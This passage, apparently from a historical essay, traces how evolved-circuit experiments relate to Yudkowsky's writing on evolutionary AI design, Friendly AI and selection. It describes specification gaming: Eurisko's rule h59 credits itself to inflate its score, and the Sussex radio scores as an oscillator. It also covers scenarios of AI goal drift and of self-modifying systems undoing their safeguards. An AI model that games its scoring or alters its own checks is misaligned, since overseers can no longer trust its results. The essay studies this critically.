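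Leitl (2001) answered that the experimenter had tacitly assumed identical chips and constant conditions. Varying the temperature and choosing the chip at random "should have been a part of the fitness function", he wrote, although everyone had learned something interesting from the omission. This is a good diagnosis, and it attributes the problem to what the experimenter left out of the fitness function. Neither man knew the answer to Sullivan's question, although Taubes had reported three years earlier that Thompson was already evolving circuits on five chips from different factories at once, while drastically changing their temperature.

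Others in the thread doubted that the chip had much to do with AI. Jim Fehlinger (2001) named Thompson, cited the story Leitl had forwarded, and objected that an evolved chip stops changing once it has solved its problem. He favoured theories on which brains keep selecting among their own connections throughout life, so he thought the chip "too static" to be a basis for AI. He had sent the story to a friend, who replied, "Already! A machine that we understand as badly as we understand ourselves." When another subscriber, James Rogers, asked what evolvable hardware had to do with the discussion, Fehlinger answered that it embodied, to a degree, the kind of selection that some neuroscientists considered the key to intelligence.

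So people on the list connected Thompson's chip with AI in the spring of 2001. Yudkowsky's part in this is harder to establish. On 4 May Sullivan asked why anyone would aspire to create minds, and Leitl told him to ask "Kurzweil, Eliezer, or that Goertzel person". That shows what Yudkowsky was known for, but not that he was following the thread. No post of his about either circuit has been found. In a message from February 2002, which Sullivan (2002) quotes in his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that evolution had "instructed" human beings to do certain things without "telling us why", and immediately noted that he was anthropomorphizing a blind process. But his example was natural selection, which he could have used without knowing about the experiments at Sussex.

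Yudkowsky also ran his own mailing list, SL4, from 2000. Web searches turn up no mention of either circuit there, but this is weak evidence that neither was discussed, because search engines cover old list archives incompletely.

Gilster's column reached a much larger audience on 29 December 2001 through Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers. A user called fm6 posted a summary, *Evolutionary Computing Via FPGAs* (2001), which drew more than two hundred comments, including one that quoted the column word for word. fm6 wrote that the "scary part" was that Thompson could not explain exactly how the chip worked. The summary also said that the chip "modifies its own logic randomly", and Gilster had similarly written of chips that "redesign themselves". In the real experiment, a program on a separate computer made all the changes to the chip's design and kept all the scores.

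The mistaken claim about self-modification affected what readers feared. One commenter asked whether people could control evolving machines at all, since a machine that can change its own logic might change the part that forbids it to do something. This is a serious question about self-modifying AI, but it did not apply to Thompson's chip. Another commenter predicted that machines would become too complex to understand and eventually exterminate humanity. Others in the thread were well informed. Several said the news was old, one corrected the mistake, and one listed seven of Thompson's papers, so curious readers could find the originals.

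Another comment described how the AI department at Edinburgh University used a genetic algorithm to schedule exams. A former student explained why more departments did not do the same. Users have to write down every criterion, including ones people would rather not state, such as senior lecturers' dislike of supervising exams early in the morning. He called this more of a social problem than a technical one.

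### The radio that "cheated"

The press presented the evolved radio as a story about disobedience. On 31 August 2002 New Scientist published Graham-Rowe (2002), *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, which begins with a circuit that "stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver". The article then says that, in essence, the circuit "had cheated". Salon used the same word two years later and added that the circuit had "hacked the system".

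Graham-Rowe made the result sound tidier than it was. He described a clear winner that turned out to be a radio, though Bird and Layzell had found the radios among the runs that failed to produce a proper oscillator. He also wrote that nobody knew how the circuit had "figured out" that a track on the board would serve as an aerial, but Bird suggested that one sudden mutation had probably let the radio frequencies in.

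The story spread quickly. By 3 September, a personal weblog had picked it up from the popular site BoingBoing in a post called *Evolving circuits* (2002). ScienceBlog's *Sine o' the times* credited "a mischievous group of transistors" with "clever sloth". A commenter in *A selforganising electronic circuit has stunned engineers* (2002), on the discussion site MetaFilter, was unimpressed. The commenter argued that it is hard to stop such a device from picking up radio signals and that the experimenters had not controlled for them, so a radio was much easier to evolve than an oscillator. If that is right, the result is poor evidence that evolution is ingenious, though the experimenters still got something other than what they wanted.

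Another report appeared on the news site of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology. The site assigned its items to joke departments, and this one was "from the unexpected-outcomes dept." A contributor called Mr_Farlops wrote that a circuit design program had unexpectedly produced a radio "rather than designing an oscillator as it was told to do". The program had followed its only instruction, Layzell's scoring formula, but a reader who saw only this notice would think it had disobeyed.

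Yudkowsky used the same site, the Foresight Institute's news pages. In about April 2002 he announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* there. The paper ends with a discussion of "seed AI", meaning an AI built to improve its own design. Mr_Farlops was contributing items at around the same time, and later sent in both the radio story and a magazine article attacking hype about AI, so at least one person was following the news on both subjects. It is plausible that Yudkowsky kept reading the site and saw the notice, but nothing more definite connects him to it.

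### Hugo de Garis

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, worked on evolvable hardware and also warned the public about superhuman machines. He began experimenting with genetic algorithms in the late 1980s. He told Taubes that in the summer of 1992 an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia explained to him that software could rewire an FPGA. It struck him that the string of bits that did the rewiring could serve as a chromosome. Thompson, who had the same idea independently a few years later, told Taubes that "making it work is the tricky bit".

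De Garis wanted to build artificial brains. In 1997 his group at a laboratory in Kyoto commissioned a machine that, according to Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge*, could evolve a circuit of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about one second. The group planned to evolve tens of thousands of such modules and join them into a brain. De Garis also predicted, in essays and interviews and then in his book *The Artilect War* (2005), that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would end in a war with billions of deaths.

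De Garis's own description of the technology supports only part of the idea that the hardware led him to the warnings because nobody could understand or predict an evolved brain. De Garis (2001) writes that evolution can produce circuits at levels of complexity "beyond the intellectual design limits of human electronic engineers". This is a claim about the power of search, and an engineer who is unable to design a circuit may still be able to predict what it will do after enough testing. De Garis also left the overall plan of the brain to people, who would specify how the evolved modules fitted together. And a war over whether to build such machines could break out even if everyone agreed on exactly how they would behave.

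Gilster's column mentioned de Garis next to Thompson, so the Extropians subscribers who opened Leitl's message read about both men together. The message mentioned de Garis's artificial nervous systems but not the war.

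## What did Yudkowsky say about building AI by evolutionary programming?

Yudkowsky was writing about evolution as a way to build AI in the same spring that the Extropians discussed Thompson's chip, and he returned to the subject several times up to 2008. He always advised against the method. In 2001 he thought it was inefficient and unsafe but might work with enough precautions. By 2008 he had decided that it was intrinsically unsuitable. He based both positions on how selection works in general, and did not use an evolved circuit to support either.

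### Directed evolution in *Creating Friendly AI*

In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, even after it had become far more capable than they were. He called this Friendly AI. In one section, he considered whether anyone should build such an AI by directed evolution, meaning an evolutionary search set up on purpose.

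Yudkowsky describes natural evolution as trial and error with zero intelligence, and evolutionary computation as the same method applied to algorithms. He accepts that evolutionary computation can sometimes beat the best work of human programmers if it gets a few million or billion tries, but he gives no example.

The "veneration of blind evolution" bothered Yudkowsky. Admirers of evolution had noticed that evolved algorithms are less modular than human code, and concluded that having to think in modules holds human designers back. He thought this might be partly right. But nobody had run a fair contest, in which people tried a billion improvements and kept the best. If they had the patience to do that, he wrote, they would "stomp any evolutionary tournament ever invented into the floor".

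Thompson had made much the same point about modules, so Yudkowsky could have got it from reading about the chip. But neither the section on evolution nor the bibliography mentions Thompson, evolvable hardware or any evolved circuit. The bibliography is a poor record of what Yudkowsky had read by 2001, though. It has only 20 entries, several of them novels, and it belongs to a later edition, since it includes a paper from 2002 and a web page accessed in 2012.

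According to the version history, Yudkowsky finished the chapter that contains the section on 21 March 2001, nearly three weeks before Gilster's column about Thompson appeared in North Carolina. The column can't have prompted the chapter, though he went on revising the text until June. Davidson's and Taubes's articles had been out for more than two years, so he could have known the story from either. If he did, he didn't use it in the section on evolutionary programming, where it would have fitted best.

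### How much thought to put into each try

His case against evolution as a method is mostly about how to divide computing power between designing changes and testing them. Suppose an AI that improves its own design has 1,000 units of computing power for changing some part of itself, and testing each proposed change takes 10. It could use 990 units to design one very good change. It could also try ten changes with 90 units of design work each, fifty with 10 each, or a hundred with none, which is blind evolution.

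Yudkowsky gave no success rates. If, for example, each blind mutation has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each of the other strategies has to match that figure with fewer tries, so its success rate per try must be higher.

| Number of tries | Thought behind each try | Success rate needed per try to match blind search |
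|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 990 | 63% |

So 90 units of thought are worthwhile if they make a change about ten times as likely to work. Yudkowsky was confident that thought would nearly always be the better choice. Natural evolution can only use the first row, and a person, who uses a whole brain on every question, is more or less limited to the last. An AI could choose any row. If it were testing a complete copy of itself, each test would use so many resources that it might as well think hard beforehand. Blind mutation would make sense only for very small components that take few resources to test, and he doubted that a mature AI would use it for anything bigger than a quicksort, a standard routine for sorting a list.

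Yudkowsky argued from general reasoning alone that the power of search is limited. He cited no measurements of how much a little thought improves the odds, which is an empirical question. He also noted that not everyone agreed with him.

### The chess player that loses everything else

The safety argument in the same section starts with a thought experiment in which somebody makes many copies of a basic AI, mutates them blindly and keeps the ones that play the best chess. Yudkowsky argues that this would strip out whatever the AI did not use for chess. A mutation that ruins some other ability doesn't hurt a copy's chess, and if it also frees some computing power, it counts as an improvement. Friendliness and any general ability to think would also disappear, because the copies are selected only for how well they play chess.

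He used the same example against people who assumed that an evolved AI would naturally want to survive and reproduce. The chess player would evolve an instinct to protect its pawns, which it can lose, but not its own memory, which nothing in the tournament threatens. Even if the programmers gave it a wish to reproduce and explained that it could do so by winning, the wish would eventually become just a drive to win at chess.

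Yudkowsky thought that even this crude arrangement might produce a superintelligence if it had around 10²⁵ operations per second of computing power. He said it would probably not be Friendly, but added, "I don't know what it would be."

Yudkowsky's thought experiment contains two of the claims that the circuits could have supported. The first is literal-mindedness, since the chess player does what the score rewards and loses everything else. The second is unpredictability, since its maker can't foresee what sort of mind will come out. Yudkowsky made his argument without a real example of selection fitting a design to the conditions of its test. Thompson's circuit would have been one, because it became unreliable outside the range of temperatures at which he had evolved it.

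He did not think the problem was hopeless. The programmers could add tests for Friendliness itself, in as wide a range of situations as possible. They could evolve single components and keep the AI's goals free from mutation. An AI that was already Friendly could also inspect each mutation beforehand, first with a tenth of its capacity and then with all of it. If the first inspection ever missed a harmful mutation, the AI should abandon the whole tournament, even if the second inspection caught it. He reasoned that the second inspection would catch a thousand harmful mutations missed by the first before both inspections missed one. This depends on his assumption, for which he had no data, that most harmful mutations are fairly easy to spot.

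He wrote that a project that took all these precautions "would probably work out okay", but he preferred not to use evolution at all, and he headed his conclusion "Evolution is Not Safe". He discussed the method at length because other people might use it. It was popular in universities, and projects based on it might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals. Evolution can also turn computing power into intelligence before anybody has a complete theory of intelligence, so a careless project with enough computers might build an AI first.

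### Eurisko, the experiment he did cite

*Creating Friendly AI* includes one surprising result from a real program, immediately before the section on evolution. In the early 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which invented and revised its own rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. Yudkowsky quotes Lenat's account of a rule called h59, which quickly reached nearly the highest score possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. The rule turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

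Eurisko's scoring system gave credit to listed discoverers, and h59 added its own name to the list, much like the radio that scored as an oscillator. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rules could not change. Yudkowsky thought this would work for the early stages of an AI but not indefinitely, and he called the problem "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI".

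So by 2001 Yudkowsky had a published example of literal-mindedness, and he did not attribute it to evolution. He wrote that Eurisko's search had low intelligence, but "not zero intelligence, as in evolution". He also concluded that a moderately mature AI would recognise this kind of cheating as bad, so the main danger was that an immature one would fail to see the consequences of changing its own goals. The same text is similarly reassuring about a well-known story in which an AI that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. Yudkowsky replied that everybody in the audience knows this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood what they know might not need any compromise in its design. He changed his mind about this sort of reassurance within a few years.

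### *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) treated evolution mainly as a design process with recurring flaws. He was writing about how to build a mind, and he hardly discussed safety in these passages.

The main bad habit is that evolution can't make several changes at once if each is harmful by itself. Human programmers make such coordinated changes all the time. His example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", but living things use them to specify just 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. One of the redundant words could instead specify a new amino acid, allowing new proteins. But organisms use these words throughout their genomes, so changing the meaning of one would damage almost everything built with it, unless millions of other mutations restored the old meaning at the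 same time.

He also argued that evolutionary computation is "generic" without being "general". With enough computing power, it can be applied to any problem where slightly better candidates get slightly better scores, but that does not make it a mind, or even most of one. Thompson's failed runs, with a score that ignored small improvements, would have illustrated the need for gradual scoring well, but Yudkowsky took his examples from biology.

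He still saw a minor use for directed evolution on small, separate tasks where performance is easy to measure. For everything else, he asked, "We are, by assumption, building an AI. Why use unintelligent design-and-test?" Like the 2001 budget argument, this is about the limits of what search can achieve, and he supports it with population genetics and general reasoning. The reference list includes no papers by Thompson, Layzell or Yaeger. The Thompson it does list is a different person, who worked on a 1993 brain-scanning study of mental imagery.

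Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and was surprised that nobody had reused its ideas, but he conceded in the paper that Lenat's results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated".

### The 2008 chapter and what the tests leave open

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on the subject is in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can invent Friendly AI at the moment it becomes necessary and add it to a finished design. He also thought that two methods AI researchers had spent decades improving, neural networks and evolutionary programming, might be the wrong ones to begin with.

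Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque because their users have no idea how a network reaches its decisions. He called evolutionary programming "stochastic", meaning that it relies on chance. He said it produces code that usually does what the user asked under the conditions of the test, but "the code may also do something else on the side". He accepted that the technique was powerful and still improving, but considered it "intrinsically unsuited to the demands of Friendly AI".

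The five-bit strings from the genetic algorithm exercise make this reasoning exact. Suppose the user wants a program that answers yes or no to each of the 32 strings, and scores candidates on 12 of them. A candidate's answers to the other 20 don't affect its score. So 2²⁰ patterns of answers, just over a million, pass every test, and only one of them is what the user wanted. Selection depends on the score, so it doesn't favour any of these patterns over the others. The way the search builds programs will make some patterns more common than others, but the user generally doesn't know which.

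Human programmers also leave some cases untested, as Pierre Marchal had pointed out in defence of evolved chips. But a programmer has some idea of what the code should do in those cases and can read it to check. Nobody intended what evolved code does outside the tests, and the code may be too tangled to read.

The unintended behavior would not necessarily be harmful, since most code that fails in a situation nobody tested is only a nuisance. Yudkowsky demanded more because his plan for Friendly AI required the AI to rewrite itself many times and keep exactly the same goal each time, so small errors would add up. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that fifty rewrites in a row all preserve it is only about 60%. A plan with fewer rewrites, or with people checking the result after each one, would give less reason to rule out evolutionary programming.

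In 2001 Yudkowsky had been willing to patch the problem with better tests and inspections. In the 2008 chapter he wanted a method that preserved the goal by construction, which no finite set of tests can provide. He argued partly that the user doesn't know what the untested part of the code will do, and partly that the search delivers only what the tests measured. He gave no experimental result for this argument, but he did offer a comparison with the year 2000 bug, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not thought about what later software would need.

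### The tank classifier

The chapter's story about things going wrong involves a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the story at length. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

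The Army story may never have happened. Yudkowsky told it again in a later book chapter, and in a comment printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen called the story apocryphal and said he had first heard it more than 25 years earlier. The Sussex experiments, by contrast, are documented in papers with measurements and named researchers. But the Army story better suited the chapter's immediate argument, which was against a proposal to give AI its values by training it on examples.

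### Hibbard's objection

The proposal came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In a 2001 paper, he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

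When Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter in 2006, Hibbard objected, first by email and then on a web page. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which was Hibbard's framework, with the primitive kind of neural network in the tank story, which Hibbard had never recommended. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve. Hibbard also thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, since it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

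Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that learning from labelled examples has a general problem that no known algorithm avoids, and that he was using the story "to vividly illustrate this general point". If so, it matters less whether the story is true, but it can't count as evidence either. In answer to the charge of stupidity, he wrote that people call a result stupid when it is far from what they wanted, a habit of thought he had "lingered in for some years" himself. He argued that a young AI could not make microscopic smiles, so nobody would have a chance to correct it about them. Once it could make them, a few frowning humans would count for little against so many smiles.

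He developed this in a second reply, which Hibbard quoted at length on 15 June. Telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from one of an empty forest, because their pixels differ, but the photographs aren't labelled with the difference that matters. An AI might be trained on three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones, and then encounter microscopic smiley faces. One rule that fits the fifteen training pictures groups the smiley faces with the smiles, and another groups them with the dogs. A bigger network doesn't help, he argued, because both rules fit the training pictures equally well.

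This is the same argument as the one about five-bit strings, but with pictures. So the tank story and the remark about evolutionary programming illustrate the same difficulty, which arises whenever a search is judged on a limited set of cases.

Hibbard answered that people agree very widely on what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it was rewarded for doing so. He also no longer wanted to fix the machine's values in advance, and instead wanted it to keep learning from people what happiness is. Yudkowsky did not think this helped. He suggested that such a machine might settle for tiny loudspeakers that chirped agreement.

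Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone does not determine how a machine will classify new cases. But this shows only that a machine could learn the wrong rule, not that it would be likely to after much richer training than fifteen pictures. Neither man had experimental evidence about how likely that was. Hibbard asked for a general proof that reinforcement learning must end badly, and did not get one.

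In the exchange, Hibbard also counted natural selection as a form of reinforcement learning, in which survival and reproduction reward a mutation. He thought that good learning algorithms tend to rely on things like "genetic mutations and inspired, crazy ideas", and that this was hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish to prove that an AI would never abandon certain principles. Yudkowsky more or less agreed about the difficulty, and concluded that such methods were unsuitable for Friendly AI. Hibbard instead took it to mean that the proof was unobtainable, and that making a good outcome "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

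### Two posts from 2008

By the time of this exchange, Yudkowsky had disowned most of *Creating Friendly AI*. He told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, though some of its criticisms of other methods still held. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post he wrote in 2008, describes the change. Late in 2002 he looked back at his 1997 plans for AI and realised what they would have done if anybody had carried them out. He decided not to write code until he knew that what he was doing was safe. He says he came to this through a better understanding of optimization, by which he means any process that searches for good solutions, rather than through an experiment.

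The post opens with a man who hoped to build a general AI and had been very impressed by evolutionary algorithms. Yudkowsky more or less persuaded him that he "couldn't just find the right fitness metric", and the man cried in horror that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky uses the anecdote to introduce his own mistakes, so he doesn't repeat the argument that persuaded the man. He comes closest later in the post, when he recalls trying to explain to such people "the smallness of the target in the search space". In other words, very few possible minds are ones that anybody would want, and a slightly wrong score will probably lead to one of the others. He supports this claim about literal-mindedness with general reasoning.

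The other post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, also dates from 2008 and appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected debate on how quickly AI might improve itself. In it, Yudkowsky objects in general terms to the hope of building an intelligence without understanding how it works. His objection is closest to the claim about unpredictability. Inman Harvey had raised the practical version of this objection about Thompson's circuits eleven years earlier.

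## Which examples did Yudkowsky use when he called evolution an alien designer?

In the autumn of 2007, the year after his exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky was writing almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. GreaterWrong, a site that republishes his essays, lists thirty from that November, and about a dozen concern evolution, judging by their titles. The best known is *An Alien God*, from 2 November. It takes its evidence from natural history, and its main text doesn't mention evolved circuits, antennas or any other result of evolutionary computation. Five days later he used a laboratory experiment on flour beetles.

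### A designer without a mind

A rabbit's legs look built for running, and a fox's jaws for tearing. Before Darwin, people explained such features as the work of a designer. Yudkowsky suspected that many people who now say "evolution" still picture one, a helpful spirit that looks over nature and decides what would be a good idea. He called it the Evolution Fairy and argued that people who picture it will make wrong predictions.

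A gene becomes more common if its effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. This process can do less than people tend to assume. The biologist George Williams remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of people. Warning people does not make a gene more common, so rattles must have spread for some other reason. Yudkowsky guesses that snakes with better rattles survive more often, perhaps because predators keep away or attack the tail instead of the head.

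A gene can spread by helping another animal, but only if that animal is likely to carry it too. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that takes one unit of resources from its bearer and gives three to a brother. A brother shares half of the bearer's genes, so on average the gene's copies gain one and a half units for each unit they lose.

Most of the essay's examples are things a kind or competent designer would have done differently. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars, and their larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. A wasp could also numb its prey with very little extra effort, but a gene for doing so would leave no extra copies of itself. Old elephants starve to death once their last set of teeth has worn out. They will have no more calves, so a gene for a painless death would not become more common. As Yudkowsky puts it, "There's no one to argue with," even though people who care about elephants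 can think of excellent arguments for the painless death.

Yudkowsky used the human retina as an example of bad engineering. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, and the nerves emerge from the front and have to pass back through it, which leaves a blind spot. Turning the cells round would help only if the nerves changed at the same time, and an animal with only half the change would be blind. He had made the same point in 2002, using the genetic code as his example.

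The taste for fat is a different sort of failure, because evolution couldn't plan for a time of plenty. Calories were reliably scarce for human ancestors, so genes for craving them spread. An engineer would have designed taste buds that made lettuce delicious to anyone who was overweight. Thompson's tone discriminator worked just as badly at unfamiliar temperatures, though Yudkowsky doesn't make the comparison.

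Yudkowsky concludes that Darwin discovered "a strange alien God". He thinks its closest match is Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He uses "alien" to mean that nobody can predict what evolution will produce by asking what a sensible person would want.

This is a narrower claim than saying that evolution is unpredictable. Yudkowsky says a theory's strength lies in what it prohibits, and he thinks a biologist who keeps track of the genes can rule out a great deal. In his view, people go wrong when they start from their own preferences. He writes that selection adds up to "something very powerful" over millions of years, but that some of its work is "incredibly poor design by human standards".

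The essay has no example of literal-mindedness, since nobody set evolution the task of making elephants happy.

### What people want instead of offspring

Yudkowsky came closer to the theme of literal-mindedness in *Thou Art Godshatter*, from 13 November, which also uses no computer or laboratory result. He asks why people do not want the one thing natural selection favours, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives it helps. Yet people use condoms, eat sweets when they are already well fed and listen to Bach.

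Yudkowsky's explanation starts long before humans, with animals whose brains could not work out that eating fat now would help a child live through the winter. Genes for brains that enjoyed fat therefore spread, because the pleasure was immediate and, in those conditions, usually went with having more descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of the pleasures they already had. Rebuilding the brain around the idea of evolutionary fitness would have been a much larger change, and nobody had that idea until the last two centuries. Yudkowsky called the result "a thousand shards of desire" and, as a human being, was glad of it.

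The lesson is that something selected by a criterion need not have that criterion as its own goal. This is slightly at odds with *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky had expected a chess player to end up wanting exactly what the tournament rewarded. People instead came to want many things other than what they were selected for. The difference may arise because a chess game is soon over, whereas a meal affects how many grandchildren someone has only decades later, if at all, which made stand-in goals more useful. The essay draws no conclusion about AI.

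### The foxes that were supposed to hold back

The beetles appear in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay from 7 November about a mistake made by professional biologists. In the early 1960s the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. In *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby (2023) describes the theory as the idea that individuals gave up some of their offspring so that the local group would not outgrow what its surroundings could support. Peter Turchin describes the groups as whole species, and explains that the theory later became known as "naïve group selectionism".

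Yudkowsky tells the story with foxes and rabbits, though he admits he had forgotten which species the biologists had actually argued about. If the foxes breed freely, they eat all the rabbits and starve. The foxes would be better off if they all had fewer cubs. But when one fox has fewer cubs, other foxes can eat the rabbits it spares, including the many cubs of foxes that did not hold back, so the gene for restraint becomes rarer within the group.

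Group selectionists could reply that groups compete too. Suppose the foxes live in scattered groups that seldom mix. The greedy groups die out, and foxes from the restrained groups move into the empty territory. Yudkowsky grants that this is mathematically possible, but only under a strict condition:

C/B < F_ST

Here C is what a fox loses through restraint, B is what the other foxes gain from it, and F_ST measures how closely related a fox is, on average, to the neighbours who benefit. The brother in *An Alien God* passes this test because 1/3 is less than his relatedness of 1/2, but a cousin, with a relatedness of 1/8, would not. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours raise four more as a result, C/B is 1/4, so the typical neighbour has to be closer kin than a half-brother, which is unlikely across a whole valley of foxes.

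Yudkowsky also gives results from a computer simulation in which altruists pay a small cost to help their group.

| Conditions in the simulation | What evolves |
|---|---|
| Groups of 25; altruism costs 3% of fitness; all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones; migrants replace 20% of deaths | A mixture of altruists and selfish individuals |
| The same, but with groups of 50 | Only selfish individuals |
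| The same as the first, but altruism costs 6% | Only selfish individuals |
| The same as the first, but with half the benefit | Only, or mostly, selfish individuals |

If altruism reduces an altruist's fitness by more than 10%, he adds, the groups must have only about five members. This is the only computer result in the essay. It models how a trait spreads in a population, and nobody used it to search for a design, so it is not an example of an evolved circuit.

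In Yudkowsky's account, observation finally settled the dispute, not mathematics. Biologists looked and found that the predators were not restraining themselves. Populations of predators and prey crash all the time.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had been too hard on Wynne-Edwards. One pointed out that rabbits under stress reabsorb their own fetuses, which looks like restraint. Yudkowsky answered that an animal which delays breeding so as to have more surviving young over its lifetime isn't giving anything up. An addition to the essay makes the same point with eggs. If, say, four big eggs each have a 60% chance of survival and eight small ones each have a 25% chance, the smaller clutch leaves more young on average (2.4 against 2), and ordinary selection will favour it. Another commenter, the editor of an economics journal, complained that the essay neglected modern work on selection at several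 levels. Yudkowsky replied that he had mentioned the revival of this idea, which the essay covers in two sentences.

### Wade's beetles

About ten years after the dispute, the American biologist Michael Wade tested in the laboratory the kind of selection that Wynne-Edwards had imagined in the wild. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) defines group selection as genetic change that happens because some populations die out or multiply more than others. Every 37 days, Wade selected among whole populations of red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*), favouring those with many adults in one part of the experiment and those with few in another. He also assessed how selection among individuals within each population affected its size.

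Wade's set-up resembles a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a population of beetles and its score is the number of adults. His work was still artificial selection, because he bred live animals. But he selected populations by counting adults rather than by eye, as a horse breeder might, and the count did not measure how the beetles lived.

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, which would take about eleven months at 37 days each, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

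Yudkowsky leaves these figures out and explains how the small populations stayed small. He asks whether the beetles restrained their breeding and lived in peace with enough food for everyone, then reports that the adults instead took to eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". He calls the result "massively obvious in retrospect".

The result makes sense given what each beetle gains. A beetle that lays fewer eggs helps to keep its population small, but it passes on fewer genes than its neighbours do. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs also helps to keep the population small, and it gets a meal and removes some of its offspring's rivals. Selection for small groups and selection among individuals therefore both favour eating eggs. In the populations selected for large size, the two should conflict, and *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures* mentions signs in Wade's results that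 they did.

The story is a little less dramatic than Yudkowsky makes it, for two reasons. Adult flour beetles already eat eggs, as *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* notes, so selection had an existing habit to strengthen. And a low count of adults could also come from slower growth or smaller clutches. Yudkowsky writes as though cannibalism were the entire explanation, but if some of the drop came from beetles that laid fewer eggs, then selection among groups had produced a bit of the restraint he mocked.

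Biologists who defend group selection cite the same kind of experiment as evidence for it. Lecture slides from the University of Utah say that most biologists doubt group selection matters much in nature, but that it was stronger in Wade's beetles than mathematical models predicted. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, who concluded that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment on it. In a discussion headed *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader objected to Yudkowsky that if the population stays low and the prey survive, it doesn't matter that cannibalism was the means.

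The groups did stay small, but this doesn't support Wynne-Edwards's theory, which was about animals that hold back from breeding. Yudkowsky never denied that group selection could work in a laboratory arranged for it. He was interested in the prediction people had made. They had correctly seen that small groups might do better, but had guessed wrongly how the groups would stay small.

### Why beetles could stand in for a circuit

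An evolved circuit could have illustrated much of this. The Sussex radio is the closest parallel, since it also scored well in a way the experimenters had not wanted.

| | The evolved radio | Wade's small populations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A circuit of ten transistors | A population of beetles |
| Score | A strong, steady signal near 25 kHz | A low number of adults |
| The hoped-for way to score well | Oscillating | Breeding less |
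| Another way to score well | Amplifying signals from nearby computers | Eating eggs and larvae |
| Who hoped | The experimenter | Earlier biologists, about wild animals |

The last row shows a weakness in the beetle example. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and some runs produced a radio instead. Wade selected for both larger and smaller populations, as one would to test whether population size responds to selection among groups, and it did. His definition of the task did not require the beetles to spare larvae. The result went against the expectations of Wynne-Edwards's school, but its members had not set the selection criterion, and their predictions were about animals in the wild. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that Wade himself was surprised.

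The beetles suited Yudkowsky's purpose better than the radio did. He wanted to show how intelligent people come to expect the wrong thing, so he needed people who had committed themselves to a prediction. Serious biologists had done so by arguing in print that predators would restrain their breeding. The laboratory result was also repulsive, which makes the gap between hope and result hard to forget, while a circuit that picks up interference from a computer is unlikely to upset anyone. The beetles are a better story for these reasons, but they aren't stronger evidence about what selection does.

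The cannibals in Yaeger's PolyWorld would have been a weaker example for Yudkowsky, because Yaeger had not been selecting for small populations and no school of biologists had predicted that his organisms would behave well.

### From the biologist's mistake to the programmer's

Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists reasoned in the wrong order. They began with an outcome they found beautiful, foxes and rabbits in balance, and then looked for a process that might produce it. Once they found group selection, they did not ask what else it would favour. He thinks somebody who had started with the process and asked how a group might stay small would have thought of cannibalism long before voluntary restraint.

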